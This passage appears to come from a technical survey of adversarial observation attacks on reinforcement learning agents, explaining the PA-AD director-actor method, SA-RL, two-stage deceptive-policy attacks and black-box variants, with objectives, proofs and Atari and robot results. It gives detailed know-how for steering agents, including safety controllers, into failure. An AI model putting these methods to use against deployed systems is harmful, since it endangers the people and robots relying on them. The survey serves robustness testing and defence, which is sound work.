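The form of the proposal depends on how the victim chooses its actions. Against a DQN agent, the director simply names a target action. The actor then looks for the observation that maximises the target's margin over its strongest rival:

g(â, s) = argmax over ŝ in B(s) of [π(â|ŝ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a|ŝ)]

Here π is the softmax of the victim's Q values, so the victim takes the target action whenever the margin is positive.

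A single FGSM step may raise the target action above its strongest initial rival but raise a third action even higher. PGD can correct for this because it identifies the strongest rival again after every step.

Sun and colleagues used FGSM against ordinary victims and 30-step PGD against Atari agents trained to resist attacks, whose choices are harder to change. Each PGD step moves a pixel by ε/10, so 30 steps could move it by 3ε, which is more than the full width of its permitted range.

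In the PGD experiments the actor minimised the cross-entropy between the victim's probabilities and the target action, which amounts to maximising π(â|ŝ) regardless of how the other actions share the remaining probability. When there are three or more actions, this objective and the margin objective can select different observations. Suppose one permitted observation gives the target action a probability of 0.40 and the other two actions 0.45 and 0.15, while another gives the target 0.36 and the others 0.32 each. Cross-entropy selects the first observation, on which the victim does not take the target action, while the margin objective selects the second, on which it does.

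### Victims that sample their actions

An A2C agent draws its action at random from the probabilities its network outputs, so an attacker can gain by shifting them even if the most likely action stays the same. The director now proposes a direction in which to shift the probabilities, with one number between −1 and 1 for each action. The numbers must sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. With three actions, the director would propose (−1, 0, 1) to move probability from the first action to the third.

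The actor's ideal task is to move the probabilities as far as possible in exactly that direction:

maximise ‖π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s)‖ over ŝ in B(s), subject to π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s) being parallel to â

A network's output rarely lies exactly on a given ray, which makes this constraint awkward for a gradient method. Sun and colleagues replaced it with a bonus for moving in roughly the right direction:

J(ŝ) = ‖π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s)‖ + λ cos(π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s), â)

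The cosine similarity is 1 if the change points exactly along â, 0 if it is at right angles, and −1 if it points the opposite way. The larger the weight λ, the more alignment with â counts relative to distance.

For example, let the victim's ordinary probabilities be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the proposed direction (−1, 0, 1). The actor has found two permitted observations:

| Probabilities | Distance moved | Cosine similarity | J with λ = 1 | J with λ = 0.5 |
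|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.283 | 1 | 1.283 | 0.783 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.510 | 0.693 | 1.203 | 0.857 |

With λ = 1, the default, the actor follows the director's proposal exactly. With λ = 0.5, it chooses a larger change that moves most of the probability to the second action, which the director did not propose.

FGSM and PGD can both increase J. As with MaxDiff, the search must start from a slightly altered observation, because at the true observation there is no change to compare with â and the cosine similarity is undefined.

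### Victims with continuous actions

For a robot, the director names a vector of target torques, and the actor minimises the distance between this vector and the victim's output:

g(â, s) = argmin over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − â‖

If the victim samples its torques from a Gaussian distribution, π(ŝ) denotes its mean. Sun and colleagues also describe a version in which the actor uses the KL divergence to match the whole distribution to a narrow Gaussian centred on â. This version makes a difference only if the victim's noise depends on what it observes. If the noise is constant, the KL divergence increases with the squared distance between the means, so both versions select the same observation.

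Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, describe the actor's task as a targeted FGSM attack. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the PGD version for a team of agents. The search starts with no perturbation, takes a small step that reduces the squared distance to the target, brings the perturbation back within the budget if it has exceeded it, and repeats. This attack selects its target actions with a critic, a network that estimates future reward or safety cost, rather than with a trained director.

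The choice of solver matters more here than with discrete actions, because FGSM can overshoot. Suppose the victim's torque is 0.1, the budget can shift it by up to 0.5 either way, and the director's target is 0.3. FGSM uses the whole budget, so if the network is roughly linear, the torque goes to 0.6, whereas PGD can stop near 0.3. If only a moderate torque would make the robot fall, an actor limited to FGSM might never make it fall.

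### How much smaller the problem becomes

The table compares what the two learned adversaries have to choose at every step.

| Task and victim | SA-RL chooses | The director chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 28,224 pixel changes | one of 6 actions |
| Pong, A2C | 28,224 pixel changes | 6 numbers that sum to zero |
| Ant, PPO | 111 sensor changes | 8 torques |
| Hopper, PPO | 11 sensor changes | 3 torques |
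| CartPole, A2C | 4 sensor changes | 2 numbers that sum to zero |

The director still reads the full image, so it has to learn to interpret the game screen, as the victim once did. Like the victim, it looks at the screen and picks one of six actions, but it tries to lose. Algorithms that learn to play Pong are therefore also suited to learning this attack. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) credits the split with making Atari-sized observations manageable for a learned adversary.

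The advantage reverses if a task has many more actions than observed numbers. Sun and colleagues recommend SA-RL in that case.

A linear example shows how the actor makes a tiny budget count. Suppose the victim's score for the target action, minus its score for the action it prefers, is a weighted sum of the 28,224 pixel values plus a constant, and the weights average 0.01 in size. With ε = 0.0002, the budget Sun and colleagues used against the DQN victim in Pong, one FGSM step shifts the gap by

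28,224 × 0.01 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.056

If the victim scores its preferred action at 1.05 and the target at 1.00, this is just enough to reverse their ranking. A perturbation with the same budget but random signs would typically shift the gap between the two scores by only 0.0003, if the weights are all the same size. If the preferred action scores 1.10, the actor would need a budget of about 0.00035.

Real networks are not linear, but a test by Sun and colleagues suggests that Pong victims are easy to steer. They picked random target actions for a DQN agent and ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.005. The victim took the target action every time. The same procedure made a similarly designed image classifier output the chosen wrong label in only 15% of cases. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the difference to training. A classifier learns to score the correct label well above the others,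 while a DQN agent learns to estimate values accurately, and nothing in its training widens the gaps between action values. The budget in this test was 25 times the one in their Pong attack, so that attack may not have been able to force every target action.

### An optimal director gives an optimal adversary

Sun and colleagues prove in their Theorem 7 that PA-AD's director and actor together form an optimal adversary against the victim if the director's policy is optimal in its own decision process and the actor solves its problem exactly. The result holds for any MDP, any fixed victim policy and any budget.

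The actor only chooses states in B(s), so no director can do more damage than the optimal adversary. To show that an optimal director matches that adversary, it is enough to find one director that does, since an optimal director does at least as much damage as any other.

Suppose the victim always takes its top-ranked action, and let a*(s) be the action that the optimal adversary induces in state s. Some permitted observation makes a*(s) the top-ranked action, so its margin there is positive. If the director names a*(s), the actor finds the permitted observation with the largest margin, which must also be positive. The victim therefore takes a*(s) in every state, as it would under the optimal adversary. The actor may show the victim a different false observation than the optimal adversary would, but this doesn't affect the reward.

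For a victim that samples its actions, the proof uses the theorem that under some optimal attack, the victim's policy π* lies on the outermost boundary of the reachable policy set. The director proposes the direction π*(·|s) − π(·|s) in each state. The actor goes to the last reachable point in that direction, which is π*(·|s) because a ray has only one last reachable point.

The argument needs an extra step for states in which the best attack leaves the victim's action probabilities unchanged, because the difference is then zero and gives the director no direction to propose. If there is a direction in which the actor can't move the probabilities at all, the director can propose it, and the probabilities stay the same. If the actor can move them in every direction, leaving them unchanged can be best for the attacker only when all actions have the same value under the optimal attack. In that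 case, any direction works equally well.

The argument is simpler for continuous actions, although the published proof does not cover them. If the director chooses torques that some permitted observation can produce, the smallest distance is zero and the victim outputs exactly those torques.

SA-RL has an optimal formulation too, so any advantage of PA-AD must come from being easier to solve.

### Where practice departs from the theorem

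Sun and colleagues' implementation falls short of the theorem's conditions in three ways: the relaxed objective J for victims that sample their actions, the approximate gradient step, and the training of the director. The attack is still valid, because the victim's return under attack remains an upper bound on its worst-case return.

The director can compensate for the relaxation because it learns from the rewards that follow its proposals. If the actor tends to miss a proposed direction, the director can learn to propose another that gives a better result. The attack loses strength only if no proposal leads the actor to the most damaging observation. Similarly, FGSM misses an optimal attack if a single gradient step can't reach the most damaging observation, whatever the director proposes.

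Sun and colleagues consider the director's training the greater problem. They argue that the losses from poor exploration in a large decision process can far exceed those from relaxing the actor's objective. They offer three small tests as evidence that PA-AD finds the optimal adversary even with the relaxation:

- In the MDP with states X and Y, the attacker could move the victim's probabilities in X anywhere within a distance of 0.2. PA-AD found the lowest-valued point, while MinBest, MaxWorst and MaxDiff did not.
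- In CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, PA-AD and SA-RL converged to the same result.
- In MountainCar, PA-AD was the learned attack that came within a point of the lowest possible score, far ahead of SA-RL.

These tests show that the director can find the right proposals in small problems, but they hardly test the relaxation, because none of them could produce the conflict between distance and direction seen in the three-action example. The reachable region in X was a disc centred on the victim's ordinary probabilities, so every direction allowed the same distance and the actor gained nothing by deviating from the one it was given. CartPole has two actions, so the cosine similarity is either 1 or −1. With λ = 1, following the director then always scores higher than going against it, because the two probabilities can move a distance of at most √2. The MountainCar victim was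 a DQN agent, for which the actor doesn't need a relaxed direction.

In another experiment, varying λ from 0.2 to 5 had little effect. In Pong, for example, the attacked score stayed between −18 and −20. The unattacked scores in this experiment match those of the DQN and PPO victims, yet the published objectives for such victims contain no λ. Sun and colleagues therefore seem to have used the distance-plus-cosine objective more widely than their description implies. If so, the actor in the robot experiments pushes the torques as far as it can instead of stopping at a target.

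### The head start

PA-AD can do damage before the director has learned anything. Sun and colleagues observe that the actor always tries to move the victim's policy as far as possible, so an attack with an untrained director resembles MaxDiff, whereas SA-RL's early attacks resemble random noise. In their learning curves for Ant, the victim's return under PA-AD starts well below normal. The director only has to improve on a working attack, and its records contain large differences in reward from the first batch.

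An attack with an untrained director resembles MaxDiff, but MaxDiff looks for the largest change in any direction, while an untrained director picks a direction at random and the actor goes as far as it can that way. In the two-state chain, the victim's average return is 7.2 without an attack, 6.0 with an untrained director, and 3.0 or 3.4 under MaxDiff with the total variation distance.

Against a DQN victim in Pong, an untrained director selects one of six actions at random. If the perturbation budget were large enough for the actor to induce any of them, the victim would take its own preferred action only one time in six and would in effect play at random. With a smaller budget the actor often fails, so the attack has less of an advantage at the start of training.

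### Other attacks under the same name

Later papers do not always use the name PA-AD for the same algorithm. *SAJA* (2025), which studies attacks on teams of agents, keeps the director and actor separate. It trains a director to choose a target action, uses PGD to find the perturbation, and trains the victims on the resulting observations as a defence. The baseline that *CIVA* calls PA-AD is a single network that outputs the perturbation directly and learns from the victim's negated reward. This is SA-RL, so its results are not evidence about the director and actor.

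### The price: access to the victim's network

The actor computes gradients through the victim's network at every step, during the director's training and during the attack. PA-AD is therefore a white-box attack, unlike SA-RL, and it needs a victim whose output changes smoothly with its input.

Sun and colleagues argue that this requirement makes PA-AD more useful to defenders than to attackers, because a developer who tests an agent already has its network. They suggest that an outsider could run PA-AD against a substitute agent, as in Huang and colleagues' black-box attack, but they did not test this. The optimality theorem would no longer apply, because an observation that makes the substitute choose the target action may not have the same effect on the victim.

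The same division of labour is possible without white-box access, and only the search for the perturbation has to change. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025), a learned policy serves as the director, picking one member of a team and a harmful action for it. A separate procedure then searches for a perturbation that induces the action, without access to the victims' networks.

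## What the director and actor achieve, and at what cost

Sun and colleagues tested PA-AD on victim agents with no training against attacks. It was the strongest attack they tried in every Atari game and in three of four robot tasks. However, most of the perturbations allowed in the Atari tests were so small that rounding to an 8-bit image would erase them. The robot results depend more on the victim, and later tests reversed some of them.

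### Atari games

Sun and colleagues trained seven DQN victims for 6 million frames each and six A2C victims for 10 million each. They then trained a director and an SA-RL adversary against each victim. Both attackers used the same learning algorithm and number of frames, 5 million against a DQN victim and 10 million against an A2C victim. Training an attacker therefore took about as many frames as training its victim.

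The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes. "Best heuristic" is the lowest score under MinBest, MinQ, MaxDiff or a 2020 variant of MinBest by Korkmaz, which takes ten gradient steps and carries momentum from one to the next. The last column gives the budget in grey levels of 1/255.

| Victim and game | No attack | Best heuristic | SA-RL | PA-AD | Budget in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
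| DQN, Pong | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 | 0.05 |
| DQN, Road Runner | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 | 0.13 |
| DQN, Boxing | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 | 0.26 |
| A2C, Pong | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 | 0.13 |

PA-AD produced the lowest score in all 13 combinations of victim and game. In Pong, Road Runner and Tutankham, it reduced the DQN victim's score to the lowest possible. It was also more consistent than the heuristic attacks. In Road Runner, the victim scored zero in every episode under PA-AD. Under MinQ, the standard deviation was 12,331, more than twice the average score, because the victim still did well in some episodes.

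Some of the other margins are too small to mean much. The DQN victim in Seaquest scored 2,304 under PA-AD and 2,337 under the best heuristic, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 38. Against the A2C victim in Pong, PA-AD's two-point lead over the best heuristic is too large to explain by chance variation across 1,000 episodes, but it could reflect variation between training runs. When Sun and colleagues varied the weight λ in the actor's objective, the default setting gave a Pong score of −19, compared with −21 in their main results.

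PA-AD outperforms the other attacks without searching more thoroughly for each perturbation. Its actor took a single FGSM step, while MinQ, MaxDiff and Korkmaz's attack each took ten gradient steps. MinBest is the closest comparison because it also took a single step, though with a different objective. MinBest left the DQN victim with 53 points in Boxing and 819 in Alien, while PA-AD left it with 19 and 256.

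After 5 or 10 million frames of training on images, SA-RL did no better than random noise. Sun and colleagues compared it with a random attack that moves every pixel up or down by the full budget. The DQN victim in Boxing scored 95 under the random attack and 94 under SA-RL, and in Freeway it scored 34 under both. The A2C victim in Seaquest scored its usual 1,752 points under both. SA-RL and PA-AD received the same amount of training, but PA-AD had more information because its actor can read the victim's network.

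A2C victims were more robust to the attack than DQN victims. In all five games tested with both, Sun and colleagues gave the attacker a larger budget against the A2C victim. In Road Runner the budget was four times as large, yet the A2C victim still scored 2,773 points while the DQN victim scored none. A likely reason is that a small perturbation can switch a DQN agent to another action but only slightly shifts the probabilities from which an A2C agent samples.

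### Budgets smaller than a grey level

Rounding a perturbed frame to whole grey levels erases any change smaller than half a level. This would remove the attack in the DQN Pong test, because its budget of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of a level.

The same is true of 11 of the 13 budgets. The two exceptions, both for A2C victims, are 0.005 in Seaquest (1.3 grey levels) and 0.002 in Road Runner (0.51 grey levels, just enough to round up to 1 rather than down to 0).

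Two real Pong frames can't differ by a twentieth of a grey level, so the perturbation carries no information about the game, but it changes the victim's actions so often that it loses every point. The network's ranking of the actions must therefore be extremely sensitive to certain patterns of tiny changes. Random noise with the same budget left the victim's score at 21, so the pattern matters and not just the size.

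Sun and colleagues suggest that small networks may contribute to this sensitivity, though they did not test a larger agent. The standard DQN has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, whereas an image classifier can have a hundred layers, and earlier work on classifiers linked larger networks to greater robustness. But size can't explain why their DQN agent was so much easier to steer than their image classifier, because the two had similar networks.

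The result is much weaker evidence about attacks on a camera feed. A camera rounds each pixel value to a whole number, and software then shrinks the image and converts it to grey before the network receives it. An attacker who tampers with the feed would need a perturbation that survives these steps. An attacker who puts a sticker on an object would change a few pixels by a large amount, which the budget forbids. Sun and colleagues' attacker can also alter all four frames in the victim's input at every step, whereas someone who controls only the camera can't change a frame that the victim has already stored.

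An attacker who can write fractional values directly into the network's input could just as well replace the whole image. Keeping the perturbation small would help only if someone were checking the inputs for tampering, and a simple check for fractional grey levels would expose this attack.

Sun and colleagues' test on Bank Heist gives better evidence about changes that an image file could contain, because its attack budgets were one and three whole grey levels. The victim, an ordinary A2C agent, scored 1,228 without an attack.

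| Attack | Score at 1/255 | Score at 3/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,223 | 1,064 |
| SA-RL | 1,132 | 928 |
| MaxDiff | 1,095 | 913 |
| MinBest | 972 | 697 |
| PA-AD | 436 | 284 |

PA-AD removed 64% of the score with a budget of one grey level, while MinBest removed 43% with a budget of three. PA-AD's advantage over the heuristic attacks therefore does not depend on changes so small that rounding would erase them. The attacker in this test still writes to the processed image, so the result does not show whether the attack would work through a camera.

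Sun and colleagues also plotted scores over a range of budgets for six of the Atari victims, and PA-AD came out ahead throughout.

### Robot tasks

For the robot tasks, Sun and colleagues used the same budgets as Zhang and colleagues and attacked the PPO victims that Zhang and colleagues had already trained. The table compares the two learned attacks, giving means and standard deviations over 50 episodes.

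| Task | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 ± 9 | 160 ± 136 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,086 ± 516 | 804 ± 130 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 ± 218 | −356 ± 307 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −872 ± 436 | −2,580 ± 872 |

The largest gap is on Ant, where PA-AD made the victim's return about three times as negative as SA-RL did. The split also simplifies the attacker's problem most on Ant, where the director chooses 8 numbers per step instead of SA-RL's 111. On the other three tasks, the director chooses about a third as many numbers as SA-RL.

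On HalfCheetah, SA-RL was stronger by 304, a gap too large to be explained by chance differences between episodes. The number of outputs can't fully explain the gap, because Walker2d has the same numbers of sensors and torques and PA-AD was stronger there. SA-RL may have benefited from a wider search. Its returns in the table are identical to those in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, which reported the best of 100 to 200 adversaries per victim, while Sun and colleagues reported the best of 50 for PA-AD. PA-AD's wins on the other tasks are more impressive because it had fewer attempts.

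Li, Lv and colleagues ran both attacks on a new set of ordinary victims, with the same tasks and budgets, in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025). The table also includes RS, the strongest heuristic attack on robots.

| Task | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
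| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

Three of the four comparisons came out the same way as before. PA-AD was the stronger attack on Walker2d and, by a wide margin, on Ant, while SA-RL was stronger on HalfCheetah. The order reversed on Hopper, where SA-RL cut the return to 79, with a standard deviation of 2, and PA-AD was slightly weaker than RS. A developer who had tested this Hopper agent only with PA-AD would have overestimated its worst-case return by more than 700.

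Ant itself is not a safe win for PA-AD. Nakanishi and colleagues attacked an Ant victim that had learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. It earned 6,583 without an attack. They trained each attacker with SAC and, separately, with PPO:

| Attacker's learning algorithm | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | −1,953 | −1,047 |
| PPO | −725 | −7 |

SA-RL was the stronger attack whether the attacker was trained with PPO or SAC. Switching from PPO to SAC lowered the victim's return by more than 1,000 under both attacks, a larger change than the difference between the attacks. The choice of learning algorithm may partly explain why two papers report different results for the same attack.

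There is less evidence on newer agents that observe images. *CIVA* includes tests on DreamerV3, a world-model agent, with a budget of 24 grey levels, about 470 times the budget in the DQN Pong test. The attack labelled PA-AD lowered the Pong score from 21 to 17 and the return on a walking task from 952 to 787. But this attack is a form of SA-RL, with no separate director and actor. The results are also averages over only five episodes, and the attack began 200 steps into each 1,000-step episode.

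Judging by the MAD results in the same tests, a real actor might have more success steering DreamerV3 in Pong than in walking. Like an actor, MAD follows gradients through the victim's network to change the victim's behaviour. It lowered the Pong score to 7, further than the directly learned perturbation did, but it lowered the walking return only to 935. No published work appears to have rerun the Atari experiment with a separate director and actor against a newer or larger agent.

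### Training time and reliability

Sun and colleagues timed both attacks on the same type of graphics card, with the same number of training steps.

| Task | Training steps | SA-RL, hours | PA-AD, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2 million | 1.92 | 1.46 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 million | 1.76 | 1.40 |
| Ant | 5 million | 4.88 | 3.76 |

PA-AD took 20% to 24% less time. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the director's smaller output, which leaves fewer weights to update. That explanation is doubtful for the smaller tasks. On Walker2d the director outputs 6 numbers instead of 17, a minor change to the network, yet the percentage of time saved was as large as on Ant. The actor's gradient step also adds computation.

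In a more recent test, PA-AD was slower to train than SA-RL. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained 1,296 PA-AD attackers and 600 SA-RL attackers against each of their victims. Training took about 935 CPU-hours for PA-AD and 275 for SA-RL, or about 43 and 28 minutes per attacker. The two papers used different hardware and their settings may differ in other ways, so neither figure is a general rule, and training time per run is not a strong reason to prefer either attack.

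The number of training runs matters much more, because few settings produce a strong attack. On Walker2d, Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD with 216 combinations each of learning rates, entropy bonus and PPO clipping threshold. Only one SA-RL setting brought the victim's return to between 1,000 and 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the 4,472 it earns without an attack. With PA-AD, about 10% of the settings brought the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000.

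Someone who tried these settings in random order would need about five PA-AD runs on average to push the return below 2,000, or roughly 7 hours at Sun and colleagues' training speed. Only one SA-RL setting achieved this, and finding it would take more than 100 runs on average and over 200 hours. Even with PA-AD, about four in five settings failed, so a single weak result from either attack is little evidence that the victim is robust.

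PA-AD is less sensitive to λ. Across the seven values that Sun and colleagues tried, the victim's return ranged from −2,597 to −2,239 on Ant and from 795 to 954 on Walker2d. Even the worst choice of λ beat SA-RL's published result on both tasks. In Boxing, the score stayed between 14 and 21.

SA-RL also gets stuck more easily than PA-AD. On CartPole, where an attack can change only four sensor readings, both attacks reached the same final result, averaged over ten random seeds, but PA-AD reached it sooner. On MountainCar, sparse rewards left SA-RL stuck at a score of −128, while PA-AD lowered the victim's score to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200. PA-AD's director has only three actions to choose from, and its actor pushes the victim towards the chosen one as hard as the budget allows, so its early attempts are more likely to delay the car noticeably.

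Andam and colleagues found all of these attacks sensitive to their settings, so they trained many attackers. Including RS, they ran 2,328 attackers against each victim, which took about 1,382 CPU-hours, or 58 days on one processor. The 24 victims had all been trained to resist attacks, and PA-AD was the strongest of the three methods against only 3 of them. A developer who wants to find a victim's lowest return therefore has to run several kinds of attack, many times each.

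## Other ways to learn the attack, and what each attacker must know

PA-AD trains its director against the victim itself, and its actor needs access to the victim's network at every step. An attacker with less access can still learn an attack, but must make up for the missing information in some other way.

### Learning the worst policy first

Qiaoben and colleagues train the attacker without the victim. In the first stage, the attacker trains an agent of its own in the same environment, with the sign of the reward reversed. The result is a "deceptive policy" π⁻ that earns as little as possible. In the second stage, the attacker makes the victim imitate this policy. In each state s, it searches for the false observation that brings the victim's action probabilities closest to those of π⁻:

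minimise KL(π(·|ŝ) ‖ π⁻(·|s)) over ŝ in B(s)

In Pong, the first stage produces a player that misses every ball. In the second stage, when the ball heads for the top of the screen and this player moves its bat down, the attacker looks for a small change to the image that makes the victim move down too. This stage involves no learning. The attacker computes each perturbation with FGSM or ten steps of PGD through the victim's network, much as PA-AD's actor does.

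The first stage takes relatively little training. On Atari, Qiaoben and colleagues trained each deceptive policy for 1 million steps, compared with 10 million for their DQN victims and 40 million for their A2C victims. The first stage depends on neither the victim nor the budget, so an attacker can reuse one deceptive policy against every agent that plays the same game.

The method rests on an assumption about the future. Where MinQ uses the victim's ordinary values, Qiaoben and colleagues make the "optimistic" assumption that the attacked victim will do about as badly as the worst possible policy:

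Q^{π_ν}(s, a) ≈ Q^{π⁻}(s, a)

This may be nearly true when the attack budget is large, but when it is small, the victim's actual values under attack lie somewhere between its ordinary values and those of the worst policy.

### Results of the two-stage attack

On the robot tasks, Qiaoben and colleagues attacked the PPO victims that Zhang and colleagues had released in 2021. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. "Best heuristic" is the lowest return under any of the critic, Snooping, MAD and RS attacks.

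| Task | Budget ε | No attack | Best heuristic | SA-RL | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.07 | 3,290 | 1,833 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 4,491 | 902 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,102 | 339 | −658 | −315 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,861 | 413 | −493 | −841 |

The two-stage attack beat every heuristic attack on all four tasks and SA-RL on three. Its win over SA-RL is most convincing on Hopper, where SA-RL did as well as in its original tests. On Ant, SA-RL did worse than in those tests, where Zhang and colleagues had reached −872 with the same budget, about level with the two-stage attack's −841. Some of the heuristic attacks also did less damage than in earlier tests. RS left the Hopper victim with a return of 2,808, although Zhang and colleagues had used it to cut the return to 794 with a slightly larger budget. So a more thorough search might have narrowed some of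 the gaps.

Sun and colleagues attacked the same released victims with PA-AD, so its results can be roughly compared with those of the two-stage attack. The results are close on Hopper (160 for PA-AD) and HalfCheetah (−356 for PA-AD). On Ant, PA-AD reached −2,580, about three times as far below zero as the two-stage attack. Qiaoben and colleagues allowed three times the budget on Walker2d, so those results are not comparable.

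For Atari they used an ℓ2 bound, which limits the typical change per pixel and lets individual pixels change by more. These are the scores of their DQN victims, averaged over five episodes:

| Game | Budget ε | No attack | Random noise | Best heuristic | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.007 | 9,402 | 7,380 | 158 | 14 |
| Pong | 0.004 | 20.5 | 19.9 | −21 | −21 |
| Space Invaders | 0.012 | 509 | 217 | 80 | 0 |
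| Beam Rider | 0.014 | 2,252 | 976 | 134 | 7 |

The two-stage attack reduced the scores of all four victims to or near the minimum. These budgets are large, at one to three and a half grey levels per pixel, and random noise alone removed more than half the score in Space Invaders and Beam Rider. The optimistic assumption is also most likely to hold at these budgets. PPO victims were more resistant. In Space Invaders, the PPO victim kept 166 of its 952 points under the two-stage attack and 172 under the best heuristic, a difference well within the variation between episodes.

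### What the first stage does not know

Qiaoben and colleagues write that their approach "generates an optimal adversary in the function space of the targeted attacks". What they prove is an upper bound on the attacked victim's return:

return(π_ν) ≤ return(π⁻) + α + Cβ₁/(1 − γ) + 2γC√(β₀/2)/(1 − γ)²

Here return(π⁻) is the lowest return that any policy can earn, and α is how far the trained deceptive policy's return is above it. β₀ (a KL divergence) and β₁ (a relative difference) measure how much the attacked victim's action probabilities still differ from the deceptive policy's in the worst state. C reflects how much those differences affect the return. The two-stage attack is provably stronger than a given rival if β₁ is small enough.

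The attacker can't choose β₁. It depends on the budget and the victim's network, which the first stage doesn't use. If the victim still sometimes takes an action that the deceptive policy never takes, β₁ involves a division by zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem therefore covers only attackers who can already make the victim imitate the deceptive policy almost perfectly.

The corridor with two traps shows the problem when the attacker can misreport the position by at most two cells (k = 2). Under the worst policy from cell 2, the victim would walk left twice into the trap and earn −0.9. The attacker can cause the first step but not the second, because every permitted reading in cell 1 makes the victim move back to the right. The victim therefore earns 0 instead of the −0.9 calculated in the first stage.

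The mistake makes no difference here, since 0 is the lowest return that any attack can force with k = 2. It would matter in a slightly different corridor. Suppose cell 2 also has a side door, behind which the episode ends with a reward of −0.2, and that one permitted reading makes the victim go through it. The worst policy ignores the door because the trap is worse. The two-stage attacker therefore keeps sending the victim left, and the victim's return is 0 instead of the −0.2 that the other reading would have produced.

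PA-AD's director would find the door. When it proposes "left" in cell 1, the actor fails to make the victim go left, the victim steps right, and the director receives the resulting reward. It learns that going left from cell 2 is worth 0 to the attacker and that the door is worth 0.2. The two-stage attacker gets no such feedback, because its deceptive policy acted directly in the environment during training, and every action it chose was carried out.

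A second problem arises when perturbations fail to make the victim follow the deceptive policy. The victim may then reach states that the policy rarely visited during its own training, where the policy's choices are less reliable. An attacker could avoid both problems by restricting the first stage to actions that some permitted observation can induce. But identifying those actions requires the victim's network during training, and the first stage would then become the director's decision process.

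### Replacing the image with a few features

In 2019, Russo and Proutiere suggested another way to give the attacker fewer values to choose, by having it change a few features of the image instead of its pixels. The features must correspond one-to-one with the observations, and the permitted perturbations must form a simple region in feature space.

They tried this on Pong, against a DQN agent that observed 84×84-pixel images. A contour-detecting filter located the centres of the ball and the two bats. Each bat moves along one axis and the ball along two, so four coordinates describe their positions. At each step, the attacker could change one coordinate by one pixel, for example by moving a bat up. That leaves at most eight possible changes, few enough for the attacker to learn with DQN.

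The victim began with the maximum score. After 500 episodes of training, the attacker had lowered that score to close to −20, almost the minimum in the game. Russo and Proutiere report the size of the change as ε = 0.013, but this must be an average over the image, because moving an object changes a few pixels by far more than the ℓ∞ budgets of the other Atari tests allow.

It is more realistic than those tests in another respect. The attacker alters only the newest frame, and every altered pixel keeps a whole-number value from 0 to 255, so rounding does not remove the perturbation. Moving an object by one pixel is also an error that a faulty tracking system could make.

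The method is limited by its need for hand-chosen features. In Pong, four positions are nearly enough, though they leave out the ball's velocity. A street scene, however, has no comparably short description. In their 2021 slides, Russo and Proutiere call feature extraction the best solution computationally, but add that reconstructing an image from the features "is not trivial".

For tasks without obvious features, Russo and Proutiere trained a network to output the perturbation directly, as SA-RL later did. They used DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous actions, on four small control tasks. For each task, they trained the attacker against one victim, then tested it on that victim and on a group that included other victims trained for the same task. The table gives the average loss of reward at ε = 0.05, with the gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues for comparison.

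| Task | Gradient attack | Learned attack on its training victim | Learned attack, average over victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 14.5% | 49.9% | 28.5% |
| CartPole | 6.3% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 1.0% | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| LunarLander | none | 17.9% | 11.8% |

As the last column shows, on CartPole and the continuous version of MountainCar the attack worked about as well on the whole group as on the victim it had trained against. On the other two tasks it lost a third or more of its effect but still did more damage than the gradient attack. An attacker who can't train against the real victim may therefore get some of the same effect by training against a similar agent.

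A learning attacker normally explores by adding random noise to its perturbations. For an attacker that has the victim's network, Russo and Proutiere also suggest replacing part of this noise with a gradient step that makes the victim's least likely action more probable. They limit the replacement to randomly chosen steps, because using the gradient constantly would bias the search towards an attack that ignores the future.

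### An attack from recordings of safe behaviour

The attackers described so far either read the victim's network or practise on an agent. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can neither read the victim's network nor practise on the victim before the attack begins. The victims are controllers trained to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low, such as the number of steps spent over a speed limit. The attacker tries to raise the safety cost, whatever happens to the reward.

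The attacker knows the victim only through 20 recorded episodes of normal, safe driving or flying. It has no access to the victim's weights, gradients or value estimates and can't test perturbations on it. The attack was typically just as strong when the recordings showed a different controller doing the same task. The attacker does need an environment that matches the task, including its reward, to train its own models.

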